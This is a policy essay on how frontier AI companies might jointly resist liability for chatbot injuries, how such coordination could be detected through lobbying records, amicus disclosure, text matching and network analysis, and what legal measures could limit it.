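Frontier developers now have several reasons to meet. The companies that signed the White House Accord in September agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Most of them also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. There is no public evidence that they have used either to discuss who should pay for injuries, but it is hard to discuss safety standards without also discussing liability.

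Technical meetings have turned into collusion before. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had used regular technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The three companies could lawfully have discussed much of the engineering, but they broke the law by agreeing to hold back improvements they could have made.

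A safety standard can also affect liability even if no one mentions a lawsuit. Suppose the developers agree that a chatbot is safe enough if it catches 90% of dangerous drug questions. At Ruth's trial, the developer shows that its model caught 92% and says it met the industry's standard. This wouldn't settle the case, since an entire industry can be careless, but it might persuade a jury. If the engineers had proposed 99%, and the companies' lawyers had argued it down because claimants would use the higher figure against them, the meeting would have become one about liability, and *Allied Tube* suggests that the companies couldn't claim automatic immunity for it. They would face less legal risk if they published the test results and let each company choose its own target.

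A waiver for "safety conversations" could make the problem worse, depending on its wording. Developers discussing an accident will naturally ask what the company told the victim and whether it paid them. If the waiver covered everything said about the accident, it might also cover an understanding among the developers about how much to pay future victims.

Litigation gives the developers another reason to talk to each other. On 12 November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a California state court. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the non-profits want a judge to stop all five from developing or releasing new models. The companies' lawyers can lawfully meet to plan a common defence and can keep much of what they say confidential. They would be expected to talk about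 liability, unlike the engineers at a safety forum.

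## How could hidden coordination be detected?

Most cooperation among AI companies is public, and the companies sign their names to it. Boysen (2026) reported in *Big Biz Coalition Backs Litigation Funding Disclosure Rule* that in September 2026 Anthropic joined Amazon, Walmart, the insurer Chubb and others in asking the federal judiciary for stricter disclosure of who pays for other people's lawsuits. It is harder to find out which members paid for and steered an association's campaign, or whether companies that signed separate letters wrote them together. A private promise, such as never to settle, usually stays secret until a lawsuit or an insider exposes it.

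### Federal lobbying reports

An organisation that employs federal lobbyists must report every quarter what it spent and which issues it lobbied on. When an association lobbies, the law treats the association as the client, so a coalition with a bland name could conceal the companies behind it. In 1995 Congress required associations to name any organisation that gave more than $10,000 in six months towards the lobbying and controlled it "in whole or in major part". If several members shared control, none of them met that test. Congress broadened this rule in 2007, and an association must now name any organisation that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter and "actively participates" in planning, supervising or controlling the lobbying.

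The National Association of Manufacturers challenged the disclosure law in court. It had more than 11,000 member companies, kept its membership list confidential, and said that hundreds of members gave more than the law's threshold. It argued that members would stay out of public debates for fear of exposure. Garland (2009), in *National Association of Manufacturers v. Jeffrey Allen Taylor, et al*, agreed that disclosure can burden free speech, but upheld the law under strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. He relied partly on a 1954 Supreme Court ruling that the public has a vital interest in knowing who pays to influence legislation.

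Suppose five developers each give an association $50,000 a quarter for lobbying on AI, and their lobbyists choose the strategy together. Under the 1995 wording of the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the association would not have had to name any of them. Under the 2007 wording, it must name all five unless it lists them as members on its website. This exception doesn't cover a member that largely controls the lobbying, but it would let these five appear on a membership page with forty company names, where readers can't tell them from members that only pay dues. An association that publishes its member list may therefore reveal less about who directs its lobbying than one that keeps the list private and must name the active members.

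The reports also leave out which side a company took on a bill, and they don't cover state lobbying or advertising aimed at voters.

### State, European and tax records

Most AI liability bills are state bills, and state lobbying registers vary widely. California requires companies that employ lobbyists to list the bills they tried to influence, but not to state their positions. Iowa requires lobbyists to declare whether each client is for, against or undecided on a bill, and Colorado has a similar rule. In those states anyone can check whether five developers declared the same position in the same week. Matching declarations would show a common position, but each developer might have reached it independently.

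In the European Union, lobbyists must generally join the Transparency Register before they can meet commissioners or senior officials. They disclose roughly what they spend and which laws they want to influence, and the European Commission publishes records of its senior officials' meetings. These records could show that an association met a commissioner's staff in the weeks before the Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive. They would not show what a French or Czech association told its own government in 2024. National freedom-of-information laws are a better way to find that out.

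American associations also file annual tax returns that anyone can read. The public version omits donors' names but lists the grants an organisation makes, so outsiders can sometimes trace money from the payer's side. In November 2010, the press connected a grant reported by the health insurers' association to the US Chamber of Commerce, revealing that the insurers had given the Chamber $86 million. The health-care bill had become law eight months earlier. This method works only when the payer is itself a non-profit, because the tax return of a developer that pays an association directly is confidential.

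### Who pays for an amicus brief?

Appellate Rule 29 requires an amicus brief in the federal appeals courts to state whether a party to the case, or that party's lawyer, wrote any of it or gave money for it. The brief must also name anyone else who paid for it, except the filing group's own lawyers and members.

Suppose Ruth Alder's case reaches an appeals court, and an association files a brief supporting the developer she is suing. The association must say so if that developer paid for the brief, but not if a rival developer that belongs to the association paid for all of it. Ordinary dues need not be disclosed in either case, because members don't pay them to fund a particular brief.

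A committee of judges and lawyers spent nearly six years trying to tighten the rule. Its proposals drew more than 400 comment letters and objections from lawyers for both claimants and defendants, according to *Some FRAP 29 amendments move forward* (2025). In April 2025 the committee rejected a requirement that groups disclose any party supplying at least a quarter of their revenue. An association with $20 million in annual revenue would have had to disclose any party that gave it $5 million or more.

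The committee kept a narrower rule, which would have treated a group's members as outsiders if they had joined in the previous 12 months and given more than $100 for a brief. This was meant to stop companies from hiding a payment by joining the week before. The Supreme Court received this version in October 2025, and it was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. In March, after senior judges raised concerns about members' privacy, Dever and Eid (2026), in *Request to Withdraw Proposed Amendments to Appellate Rules 29 and 32*, asked the Court to return the whole package. The Court didn't forward it to Congress.

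The privacy concern has a serious history. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the names of members of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation whose supporters risked losing their jobs or being attacked. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation campaigned against the disclosure rule and called it "disastrous" in *U.S. Courts Withdraw Disastrous Donor Privacy Rule Change for Amicus Filers* (2026). Disclosure is much less dangerous for Google than it was for the NAACP's members, but the rule would have treated them alike.

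The committee voted 5–1 in April to drop the new-member requirement, and Eid (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*, sets out the text that remained:

- A group must name anyone who gives or pledges more than $100 for a brief, except its lawyers and members, however recently they joined.
- It must disclose whether a party to the case owns or controls most of it.
- It must describe its history and interests, and give its date of creation if it is less than a year old.

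The judiciary's main rules committee unanimously approved this version on 3 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced by Judicial Committee* (2026). It still needed approval from the Judicial Conference, the courts' policy-making body, and then the Supreme Court, so the old rule remained in force on 1 December 2026. On the usual timetable, the new rule can't take effect before December 2027. It would expose a front group that a developer had set up a month earlier, but a developer could still pay for a brief through an established association without being named.

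The disclosure that Anthropic and the other companies requested in September would instead help defendants, because a developer could learn from it whether an investor was financing Ruth's lawsuit. One reason to treat investors differently from groups that file amicus briefs is that an investor may influence whether a claimant settles, while an amicus group has no such power. But Ruth could still face several briefs without knowing that her opponent's rivals had paid for them.

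### Lawsuits and insiders

Discovery can produce drafts, emails and invoices that disclosure laws don't require, but only if they are relevant to the claim. If Ruth says the developer carelessly left its medication filter off, its messages to a rival about similar filters are probably relevant, while those about a Senate bill probably aren't. Someone who alleges an illegal agreement could request both kinds of messages, but has to persuade a judge that the agreement is plausible before seeing either.

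Political messages have extra protection. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, a case about California's ban on same-sex marriage, a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the First Amendment shielded a campaign's private discussions of strategy from its opponents. An association could make the same argument about its members' emails. A party that withholds documents as confidential legal advice must still usually list them, with dates, authors and recipients. Such a list can show, for example, that five companies' lawyers exchanged forty messages in the week before all five rejected a settlement, though not what they wrote.

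Public-records requests can be quicker. A request to a governor's office may turn up a lobbyist's email with a draft amendment attached, and the attachment may name the company whose employee wrote it. But Congress has exempted itself from the federal public-records law, and some state legislatures have exempted themselves from their states' laws.

Insiders can reveal documents that no request would reach, as a former paralegal did with the tobacco companies' papers. The law rewards some insiders who report crimes. The first company to report a price-fixing cartel can avoid criminal prosecution, and since July 2025 the Justice Department has offered individuals 15% to 30% of the criminal fines that result from their reports, if the fines are at least $1 million. But a lobbyist who knows that five developers secretly wrote one letter has no crime to report, because joint lobbying is legal.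 If a lawyer knows of a promise never to settle, it is unclear whether the promise is illegal, and the lawyer's duty of confidentiality may forbid reporting it. California's frontier AI law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it wouldn't normally cover the lobbyist or the lawyer.

### Matching text

Researchers have used shared wording to trace who writes laws. *The Legislative Influence Detector* (Burgess, Giraudy and colleagues, 2016) first used a search engine to find pairs of documents that might be related, because comparing every state bill with every other would take too long. It then aligned each pair to find their most similar passage. An alignment program adds points for matching words and subtracts points for changed or missing ones. If a match earns two points and a change loses one, a 30-word passage with three altered words scores 51, compared with 60 for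 an exact copy, so light editing doesn't hide the copying.

The program found 14,137 cases in which a state bill reused text from a model bill, and 45,405 in which one bill reused text from another. Legislators often copy bills from other states, but a lobbyist may have written the original.

"Copy, Paste, Legislate" (2019), an investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, searched nearly a million bills from all fifty states and Congress for text from known model bills. It found more than 10,000 bills over eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from models, of which more than 2,100 became law. One of its main examples was the Asbestos Transparency Act, a liability bill that sounded as if it would help people with asbestos disease, but that companies had written to make compensation harder to get. The search could find only copies of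 models that the reporters already had, so it would have missed a liability shield that a company drafted privately and emailed to one senator.

These methods need checking against other evidence, because similar wording can have innocent causes. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2020) tested a measure of text reuse on 500,000 state bills. Bills shared more text when their sponsors had similar ideologies and when a national body of legislatures had classed them as the same kind of policy. Shared text therefore reflects real similarities between bills, but some of it comes from people with similar views borrowing from each other.

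Shared mistakes are more revealing than shared arguments. If a second group had repeated the Rhode Island Business Coalition's mistake about "non-users", for example, one group would very likely have copied the other, or both would have used the same old draft. Two people reading the current bill are unlikely to both invent a limit it doesn't contain.

### Did two developers write their letters together?

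Suppose two developers send separate letters opposing a strict liability bill, and several paragraphs are almost the same. Either the developers drafted the letters together, or both drew on a common source, such as an association's published letter. Before comparing the letters, an investigator puts the chance of joint drafting at 20%. The investigator estimates that this much overlap would appear 60% of the time with joint drafting and 15% of the time with a common source.

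Out of 100 such pairs of letters, developers would have drafted 20 together, and 12 of those (60%) would show the overlap. In the other 80, they would have used a common source, and 12 of those (15%) would show it too. Half of the 24 overlapping pairs would have been drafted together, so the overlap raises the chance of joint drafting from 20% to 50%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

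(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 50%

The result depends heavily on the investigator's estimates.

| What changes | Chance they drafted together |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The starting chance is 5% | 17% |
| The starting chance is 50% | 80% |
| Overlap is likelier with a common source (50%, not 15%), because an association gave every member a template | 23% |
| The letters don't overlap | 11% |

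The last row shows why a lack of overlap is weak evidence against coordination. Companies can hide joint drafting by rewording the letters, which a chatbot can do in seconds. Chatbots could also create false matches if two lobbyists who had never spoken asked the same model for arguments against the same bill.

Comparing a second pair of letters from the same companies may add very little, because companies that used an association's template once will probably use it again. A different kind of evidence helps more. For example, the file properties of one developer's letter might list an employee of the other as its author. If this would happen 20% of the time with joint drafting and 1% of the time without it, finding it raises the chance of joint drafting from 50% to about 95%.

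Knowing for certain how a letter was drafted would not settle whether the developers coordinated or whether they broke the law. In the example, an association's private template counts as a common source, but using one is also a form of coordination. The developers may also lawfully write a letter to legislators together. An illegal agreement about settlements or contract terms would probably never appear in a letter.

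Investigators can need more than the text of public comments to find out who organized them, as the 2017 dispute over net neutrality shows. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had secretly paid for a $4.2 million campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of them, many using the names of real people who hadn't agreed. A teenage college student had submitted about 7.7 million opposing the repeal, under invented names. A text-matching program could flag both sets as mass-produced, but the attorney general needed the power to demand records to find out who was behind each. Her investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew their contractors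 were faking consent.

### Who signs with whom?

Network methods look for groups that repeatedly act together. Researchers link two groups each time they sign the same brief, then look for clusters and the groups that connect those clusters. *The Evolution and Formation of Amicus Curiae Networks* (Box-Steffensmeier and Christenson, 2014) did this for briefs filed in the Supreme Court from 1930 to 2009. *Quality Over Quantity* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt, 2013) measured a group's power by its position in the network, using cases from 1946 to 2001. It found that the power of the groups on each side was associated with the justices' votes mainly when the two sides had filed a similar number of briefs.

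Six joint filings by technology associations give a small example.

| Filing | CCIA | TechNet | NetChoice | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief for Amazon against the FTC (2023) | Yes | No | Yes | Chamber of Progress |
| Letter against New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | Chamber of Progress, BSA, R Street |
| Brief for Anthropic on the authors' class action (2025) | Yes | Yes | No | Consumer Technology Association |
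| Brief in OpenAI's copyright case (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Brief on Anthropic and the Pentagon, California (2026) | Yes | Yes | No | ITI, Software & Information Industry Association |
| Brief on Anthropic and the Pentagon, Washington (2026) | Yes | Yes | No | ITI, Software & Information Industry Association |

CCIA took part in all six filings, and TechNet and NetChoice signed together only once. An investigator looking for the organiser of a joint campaign would therefore start with CCIA. But six filings are too few to establish a pattern, and the two Pentagon briefs are one effort. CCIA may also appear in all six because it files more briefs than anyone else.

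The bigger problem is attributing an association's positions to its members, as with the RAISE Act letter. Counting membership as agreement in the network would link Google, a CCIA member, to all six filings, including both briefs that helped its competitor Anthropic against the Pentagon.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) addressed part of this problem by looking at grants and their timing. It compared charitable grants by large companies' foundations with the comments that companies and non-profits sent to federal agencies. After a company's foundation gave to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same proposed rules as the company, and its comments became more similar to the company's. If the two had always agreed, their comments would have been similar before the grant too. The study still can't show whether the company asked for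 the comments, because the company might give money to groups that it expects to comment soon.

The same design could test whether think tanks and advocacy groups start to oppose liability bills after AI developers fund them. It would need dated grant records, which corporate foundations publish but companies that give directly usually don't.

### Scoring the gap between a company and its association

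InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks lobbying on climate policy, measures whether companies' associations contradict them. Its analysts collect a company's statements, consultation responses and other evidence of lobbying. They score each item on a five-point scale from strong support to strong opposition, using climate science and government policy as benchmarks. A weighted average gives the company a score from 0 to 100 for its own lobbying. A second score from 0 to 100 reflects its associations' positions, with more weight for closer ties such as a board seat. InfluenceMap combines the two scores into a grade from A+ to F. In a 2023 study of nearly 300 large companies, it judged that 58% were at risk of "greenwash" because their lobbying didn't match their climate promises.

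On AI liability, the clearest gap so far between companies' positions and their trade association's concerns the Illinois audit bill. If support scores +1 and opposition −1, OpenAI and Anthropic each score +1 and TechNet, to which both belonged, scores −1, the largest gap possible. This doesn't show that either company was insincere, since both may have lost the argument inside TechNet. What they did next would be better evidence, because a company that publicly corrects its association or leaves it, as Anthropic left ITI over chip exports, is more credible than one that keeps paying dues and stays quiet.

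Climate policy also has an agreed benchmark that AI liability lacks. InfluenceMap can compare a lobbying position with the emissions cuts that scientists say are needed, but no comparable body of evidence shows that strict liability is better than negligence for chatbots. A scorer who assumed strict liability was better would mark an honest defender of negligence as an opponent of accountability. A fairer method would measure only how far a company's position differs from its trade association's on each clause, such as who bears the burden of proof and whether victims can sue.

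That still requires the company to have stated a position. The frontier developers have taken no public position on the four federal liability proposals, so there is no gap to score.

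## What could limit joint resistance, and what would each measure cost?

Congress can't forbid AI companies to lobby together, because the First Amendment protects their right to petition the government, including through an association. Legislators have milder options. They can make joint resistance public, police private agreements that might accompany it, or write rules that rival companies have reason to disagree about.

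### Naming who pays

Existing disclosure rules reveal little about which members direct an association's campaign. A stricter law could require the association to report, for each bill, which side it took, which members paid more than a set amount for the campaign, and which had formally objected. A Rhode Island legislator could then see whether OpenAI had supported or opposed TechNet's letter against strict liability.

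Companies rarely volunteer such information. InfluenceMap's *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) checked what 450 companies published about their climate lobbying. Nearly three-quarters reported something about their own lobbying, but only 15% gave a complete and accurate account, and almost 90% said little or nothing useful about their trade associations. InfluenceMap has some interest in finding self-reporting poor, because it promotes its own database as part of the solution. It found better reporting in Europe, which it thinks is probably due to investors and EU reporting rules.

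Lists of signatories can mislead too. An industry letter attacking the EU's carbon price claimed about 1,300 signatories, but Politico's *Big EU lobby groups exaggerated industry support for attack on carbon price* (2026) reported that some of the firms denied supporting its demands. Requiring associations to hold each signatory's written consent would cost almost nothing.

Forcing associations to name their members raises a constitutional problem in the United States. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court protected the NAACP's membership list because the state's reasons for wanting the names didn't justify the danger to members. The Court extended this protection in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give its attorney general the names of their main donors, in confidence, to help detect fraud. The state had accidentally published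 nearly 2,000 of the donor forms and had hardly ever used one to open an investigation. The Court held, 6 to 3, that a state must tailor such a demand narrowly to its purpose, and it struck down the rule for all charities, including those whose donors had nothing to fear.

*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) is more favourable to disclosure. The ruling let companies spend unlimited sums on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld rules that make political spenders identify themselves, partly because voters and shareholders can use the information.

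A rule limited to large payments for lobbying on a named bill would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. A demand for an association's full membership and dues records would look much more like California's. Small members would bear the main burden of disclosure. A start-up that depends on Google's cloud might leave an association rather than appear in a public report as paying for a campaign that Google dislikes. A threshold of, say, $50,000 per bill would spare most start-ups and still cover the frontier developers.

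### Shareholder pressure and the climate record

Since 1942, a federal rule now called Rule 14a-8 has let shareholders put proposals in the voting papers that a listed company sends to all its owners. The proposals usually don't bind the company, but Attanayake (2026) notes in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* that companies can feel pressure to take them seriously. Climate campaigners have used these proposals to make oil companies compare their trade associations' lobbying with the companies' own promises.

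In 2021 a majority of ExxonMobil's shareholders voted for such a review. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the company examined 56 associations, the 5% of its memberships that it thought were active on climate policy. It left the Independent Petroleum Association of America (IPAA) in 2022, partly because the association had opposed strong methane rules. *Exxon leaves oil lobbying group over climate differences* (Hiar, 2024) reported that Exxon disclosed its departure only in January 2024.

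Several European companies also left associations, though they often kept other memberships.

| Company | Associations it left | Related memberships it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Total | The US refiners' association, the Canadian producers' association and the American Petroleum Institute (API) | – |
| Shell | The US refiners' association | API |
| BP | The US refiners' association and two groups in the western states | API |
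| Equinor | IPAA | API |
| ExxonMobil | IPAA | 11 state or regional groups that coordinate with IPAA |

The table combines reports by Fortune (2021), Quartz and Hiar. Its API memberships are those Quartz listed at the time. Shell's first review covered 19 associations and found some disagreement with nine and serious disagreement with one, according to Kallanish Energy's *Citing differences, Shell walks away from U.S. refining lobby*. Shell quit only that one. Bloomberg concluded that companies under investor pressure had generally avoided meaningful action.

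A company that disagrees with its trade association can have more influence by staying and arguing than by leaving. *Industry lobbying rifts over climate change growing* (Axios, 2019) reports that the main American cement association endorsed a market-based climate policy partly because of pressure from LafargeHolcim, a large member. The article's source was a LafargeHolcim official, who had a reason to credit the company.

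Associations have changed their climate lobbying more slowly than companies. InfluenceMap's *European Industry and the EU’s Climate Policy 2024–29* (2025) scored nearly 200 European companies and 80 associations. Between 2019 and 2025, the share whose lobbying fully matched climate science rose from 3% to 23% among companies, but only from 2% to 12% among associations. InfluenceMap suspects that associations tend to adopt the positions of the few members that object most strongly. Some companies bypassed them by forming rival groups, such as the Corporate Leaders Group. AI developers that accept a liability rule could do the same. But the study can't separate the effect of investors from that of cheaper clean energy, which gave many companies other reasons to support climate policy.

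Shareholders would have less power over AI developers. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders together control most of those at its parent, Alphabet. Outside shareholders can't outvote them, but they can embarrass management. If a founder with 60% of the votes opposes a proposal and it still gets 24% of the total, it has won three-fifths of the other votes.

The rule may also disappear. On 16 September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to rescind it, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's powers and that state law should decide the matter (SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026)). It also cited the cost to companies of a growing number of proposals, which rarely win majorities and many of which shareholders withdraw after a compromise, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8*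 (2026). Those withdrawals may be the best sign that the rule works, since shareholders who get the report they wanted no longer need a vote.

If the SEC rescinds the federal shareholder proposal rule, shareholders would usually have to pay to send out voting papers themselves, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*. The proposal was still pending on 1 December, when McRitchie (2026) urged Congress in *Lobby Day* to oppose it. In *Citizens United*, the Court answered concerns about shareholders who dislike their company's politics by pointing to their votes, an answer that becomes weaker if shareholders can no longer easily call a vote.

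### Promises by the developers themselves

A developer could promise to announce whenever an association it funds opposes a bill the developer supports, or promise never to seek protection from negligence claims. Such promises cost little and raise no constitutional problem if companies make them freely, but companies can easily drop them.

The White House Accord of September 2026 shows how weak joint promises can be. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the accord is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and includes no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. It also argues that the signatories already ran every control listed and would gain if Congress later made those controls compulsory for smaller rivals. AI Central had already accused the companies of seeking to capture their regulators, but its claims about the text are easy to check.

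Joint promises by competitors also carry legal risk, as the *Buist* antitrust suit showed. A promise about lobbying is much safer than one about the pace of development, and safer still if each company writes its own. The best check on companies would be legislators quoting those promises back to them.

### Conditions on an antitrust waiver

Congress or the agencies could let developers coordinate on safety on the condition that officials attend, someone keeps minutes and liability stays off the agenda. Dario Amodei, who asked for the waiver, wanted the government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

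Under one precedent, the Defense Production Act of 1950, competitors have a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may attend the meetings, and records must be kept. In August 2020 the government used this procedure to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic. That case shows that competitors will accept such conditions in an emergency, but not that the conditions prevent private conversations afterwards.

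A ban on discussing liability would be the hardest condition to enforce. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists liability allocation among the legal risks that companies must manage if they agree to slow down, so the companies' lawyers would want to discuss it. A total ban would be unrealistic, but a waiver could exclude specific subjects, such as settlement amounts, contract terms with customers, the purchase of insurance and positions in pending lawsuits, while allowing companies to compare test results. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly advises companies to define any project narrowly, limit what they exchange and keep making their own decisions.

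Engineers may say less about a near-accident if Ruth Alder's lawyers could later read the minutes. Congress could protect factual reports of accidents from use as evidence, but too broad a protection would let the companies hide what they knew. A waiver that required members to give up lobbying in exchange for immunity would invite a First Amendment challenge. The waiver could instead leave any agreement on the excluded subjects unprotected.

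Business review letters would be a more modest alternative to an antitrust exemption. A company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it intends to sue. Several antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted preferred these letters because the department can tailor one to a particular project, though one expert wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

### Protecting insiders and dissolving associations

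Since 2020 a federal law has protected employees who report criminal antitrust violations from retaliation. An employee who reports that rivals fixed a contract term is probably covered, but one who reports a promise never to settle may not be, because the promise may not be a crime. Congress could extend the protection to anyone who tells an enforcement agency about an undisclosed agreement among competitors concerning claimants, customers or insurers.

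Whistleblower protection would cost little, and it might work even if few people used it, since each executive would have to trust everyone else in the room. It should not cover disclosures of lawful lobbying strategy, which the First Amendment partly protects, and it would have to respect lawyers' duty of confidentiality. Even narrow protections can fail politically. Utah's HB 286 would have given whistleblowers at AI developers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after a White House letter called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Measures aimed at trade associations would not have prevented that letter.

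Dissolving an association is the most drastic measure. So far it has worked by consent, when cigarette makers facing dozens of state lawsuits agreed to it in a 1998 settlement. Under the settlement, officers of any new tobacco association couldn't work for its members, its lawyers had to be independent of them, and it had to keep board minutes for five years. The companies also promised not to oppose certain state laws against youth smoking, even through third parties.

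A government that tried to impose such terms on an association because of its opinions would almost certainly lose in court. Alabama kept the NAACP out for eight years, until the Supreme Court ordered the state in 1964 to let it back in. There is no evidence of fraud by the AI associations that would justify anything like the tobacco terms. If a court did find fraud, requiring independent lawyers and minutes would be a better remedy than closing the association, because its members could form another within a month.

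### Liability rules that split the industry

A liability shield can unite or divide an industry, depending on its conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shield would save each of two developers $60 million a year in expected claims. If the condition is a published safety plan costing $1 million, each gains $59 million and both lobby for it. If the condition is passing an independent audit that costs $10 million, a careful developer still gains $50 million. A careless one that must also spend $80 million fixing its systems would lose $30 million, so it would prefer the bill that requires only a plan.

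There is some evidence from Illinois that audits divide the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic backed compulsory audits there and TechNet opposed them, though that law contains no liability shield. Smaller companies also have reason to object, because audits are a fixed cost and so a greater burden for them. Townhall's columnist points out that Amodei's essay, which calls for audits, doesn't mention product liability.

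Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they examine. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claims that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)). A state could address such doubts by choosing the auditor and withdrawing the shield from any developer that hid something. Victims would still bear their losses if the audit missed a danger. A state could instead treat a passed audit as evidence of care that Ruth may rebut, so she could still pursue her claim. Several state courts have struck down damages caps under their own constitutions, so some might also strike down a complete shield.

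Compulsory insurance would divide companies by charging them different premiums. If every developer needed $500 million of cover, and insurers charged a careful one 1% and a careless one 4%, the careful one would pay $5 million a year and the careless one $20 million. But insurers have little data on AI accidents, and one faulty model could injure people in thousands of places at once. Since January 2026 insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to ordinary business policies. Requiring cover that nobody sold would in effect ban the product. Even at 1%, a start-up with $50 million in assets would spend a tenth of them on premiums each year, so the required amount would have to depend on a company's size. If developers formed their own insurance pool, the rule could unite them, since they would share the cost of every claim.

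Sharing liability between developers and deployers would set companies against each other in the legislature and in court. A statute could make each pay for its own fault, make the developer cover a bankrupt deployer's share, and void contract terms that put the whole burden on the customer. Home-care agencies would then have reason to support a bill that developers opposed. At trial, Ruth's agency would try to prove that the developer had left the medication filter off by default, the developer would try to prove that the agency had never turned it on, and both arguments would help Ruth. Trials would take longer, and deployers might be careless if they expected the developer to pay, so the agency should keep its own 30% share.

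None of these rules restricts speech. Their main weakness is that a legislature has to pass them despite the opposition they are meant to divide.

### Preemption in exchange for duties

Many technology companies want one national standard, so Congress could offer to preempt state AI laws if they accept federal duties. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws without such duties, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it.

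Later drafts offered more. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the Great American AI Act paired its three-year freeze on state laws with twice-yearly audits of frontier developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

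The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). In return, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would keep laws of general application, rules for deployers and users, and protections for minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

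Ruth's negligence claim would survive this bargain. A strict liability law like Rhode Island's probably would too, because the bill doesn't list compensation among the barred subjects. But developers could cite *Durnell* to argue that a jury award for a missing warning imposes a new transparency obligation. One sentence preserving all state claims for damages would rule out that argument. Developers' reactions to that sentence would show whether they wanted uniform safety rules or less liability.

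Trahan's November outline would let states keep stronger laws. That protects victims better but gives companies less to gain from a deal. Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA wasn't among the nine organisations her office quoted in praise of the original bill. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, told the December panel that he wanted consistent rules, not preemption "for its own sake". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections, so that a national law could be both strict and consistent. Companies would have to accept the duties, and states would have to trust Congress to update them.

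### Who organises for liability?

AI companies face organised opponents with their own interests. Trial lawyers, represented nationally by the American Association for Justice, campaign against damages caps and liability shields. They usually take a share of what a client wins, so they can bring cases for people who couldn't otherwise afford to sue. They also have reason to dislike no-fault funds that would pay victims quickly but leave lawyers less work.

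Insurers can oppose AI liability rules or support them. They opposed Maryland's chatbot bill, and Chubb joined Anthropic in asking for disclosure of who funds lawsuits. But a law requiring insurance would bring them customers, and they might support it if it also capped their losses.

Consumer and family groups care most about the right to sue, while safety groups often put more weight on preventing catastrophes. A safety group might accept a liability shield in exchange for strong audits, a trade that a parents' group would reject. Still, thirty organisations, including Public Citizen, ParentsSOS and the Future of Life Institute, jointly asked Senate leaders in February 2026 not to override state AI laws. Townhall's columnist objects that investors in Anthropic, such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also finance parts of the safety movement. That is a good reason to apply any new disclosure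 rule to both sides, though it doesn't make the movement's arguments wrong.

Some business leaders favour liability too. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, published a roadmap in November that included AI liability rules, according to Lau and colleagues. Sacks defends product liability from the right and rejects any approval process that would replace it. He would probably oppose many of the new rules that consumer groups want but could be their ally against a liability shield.

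### The case for leaving joint advocacy alone

Legislators often don't understand the technology they write rules for, and companies know things about it that nobody else does. Schruers pointed to state laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. Companies that must comply with both requirements are likely to notice the conflict first. Legislators can use what companies tell them without accepting the associations' conclusion that victims shouldn't be able to sue.

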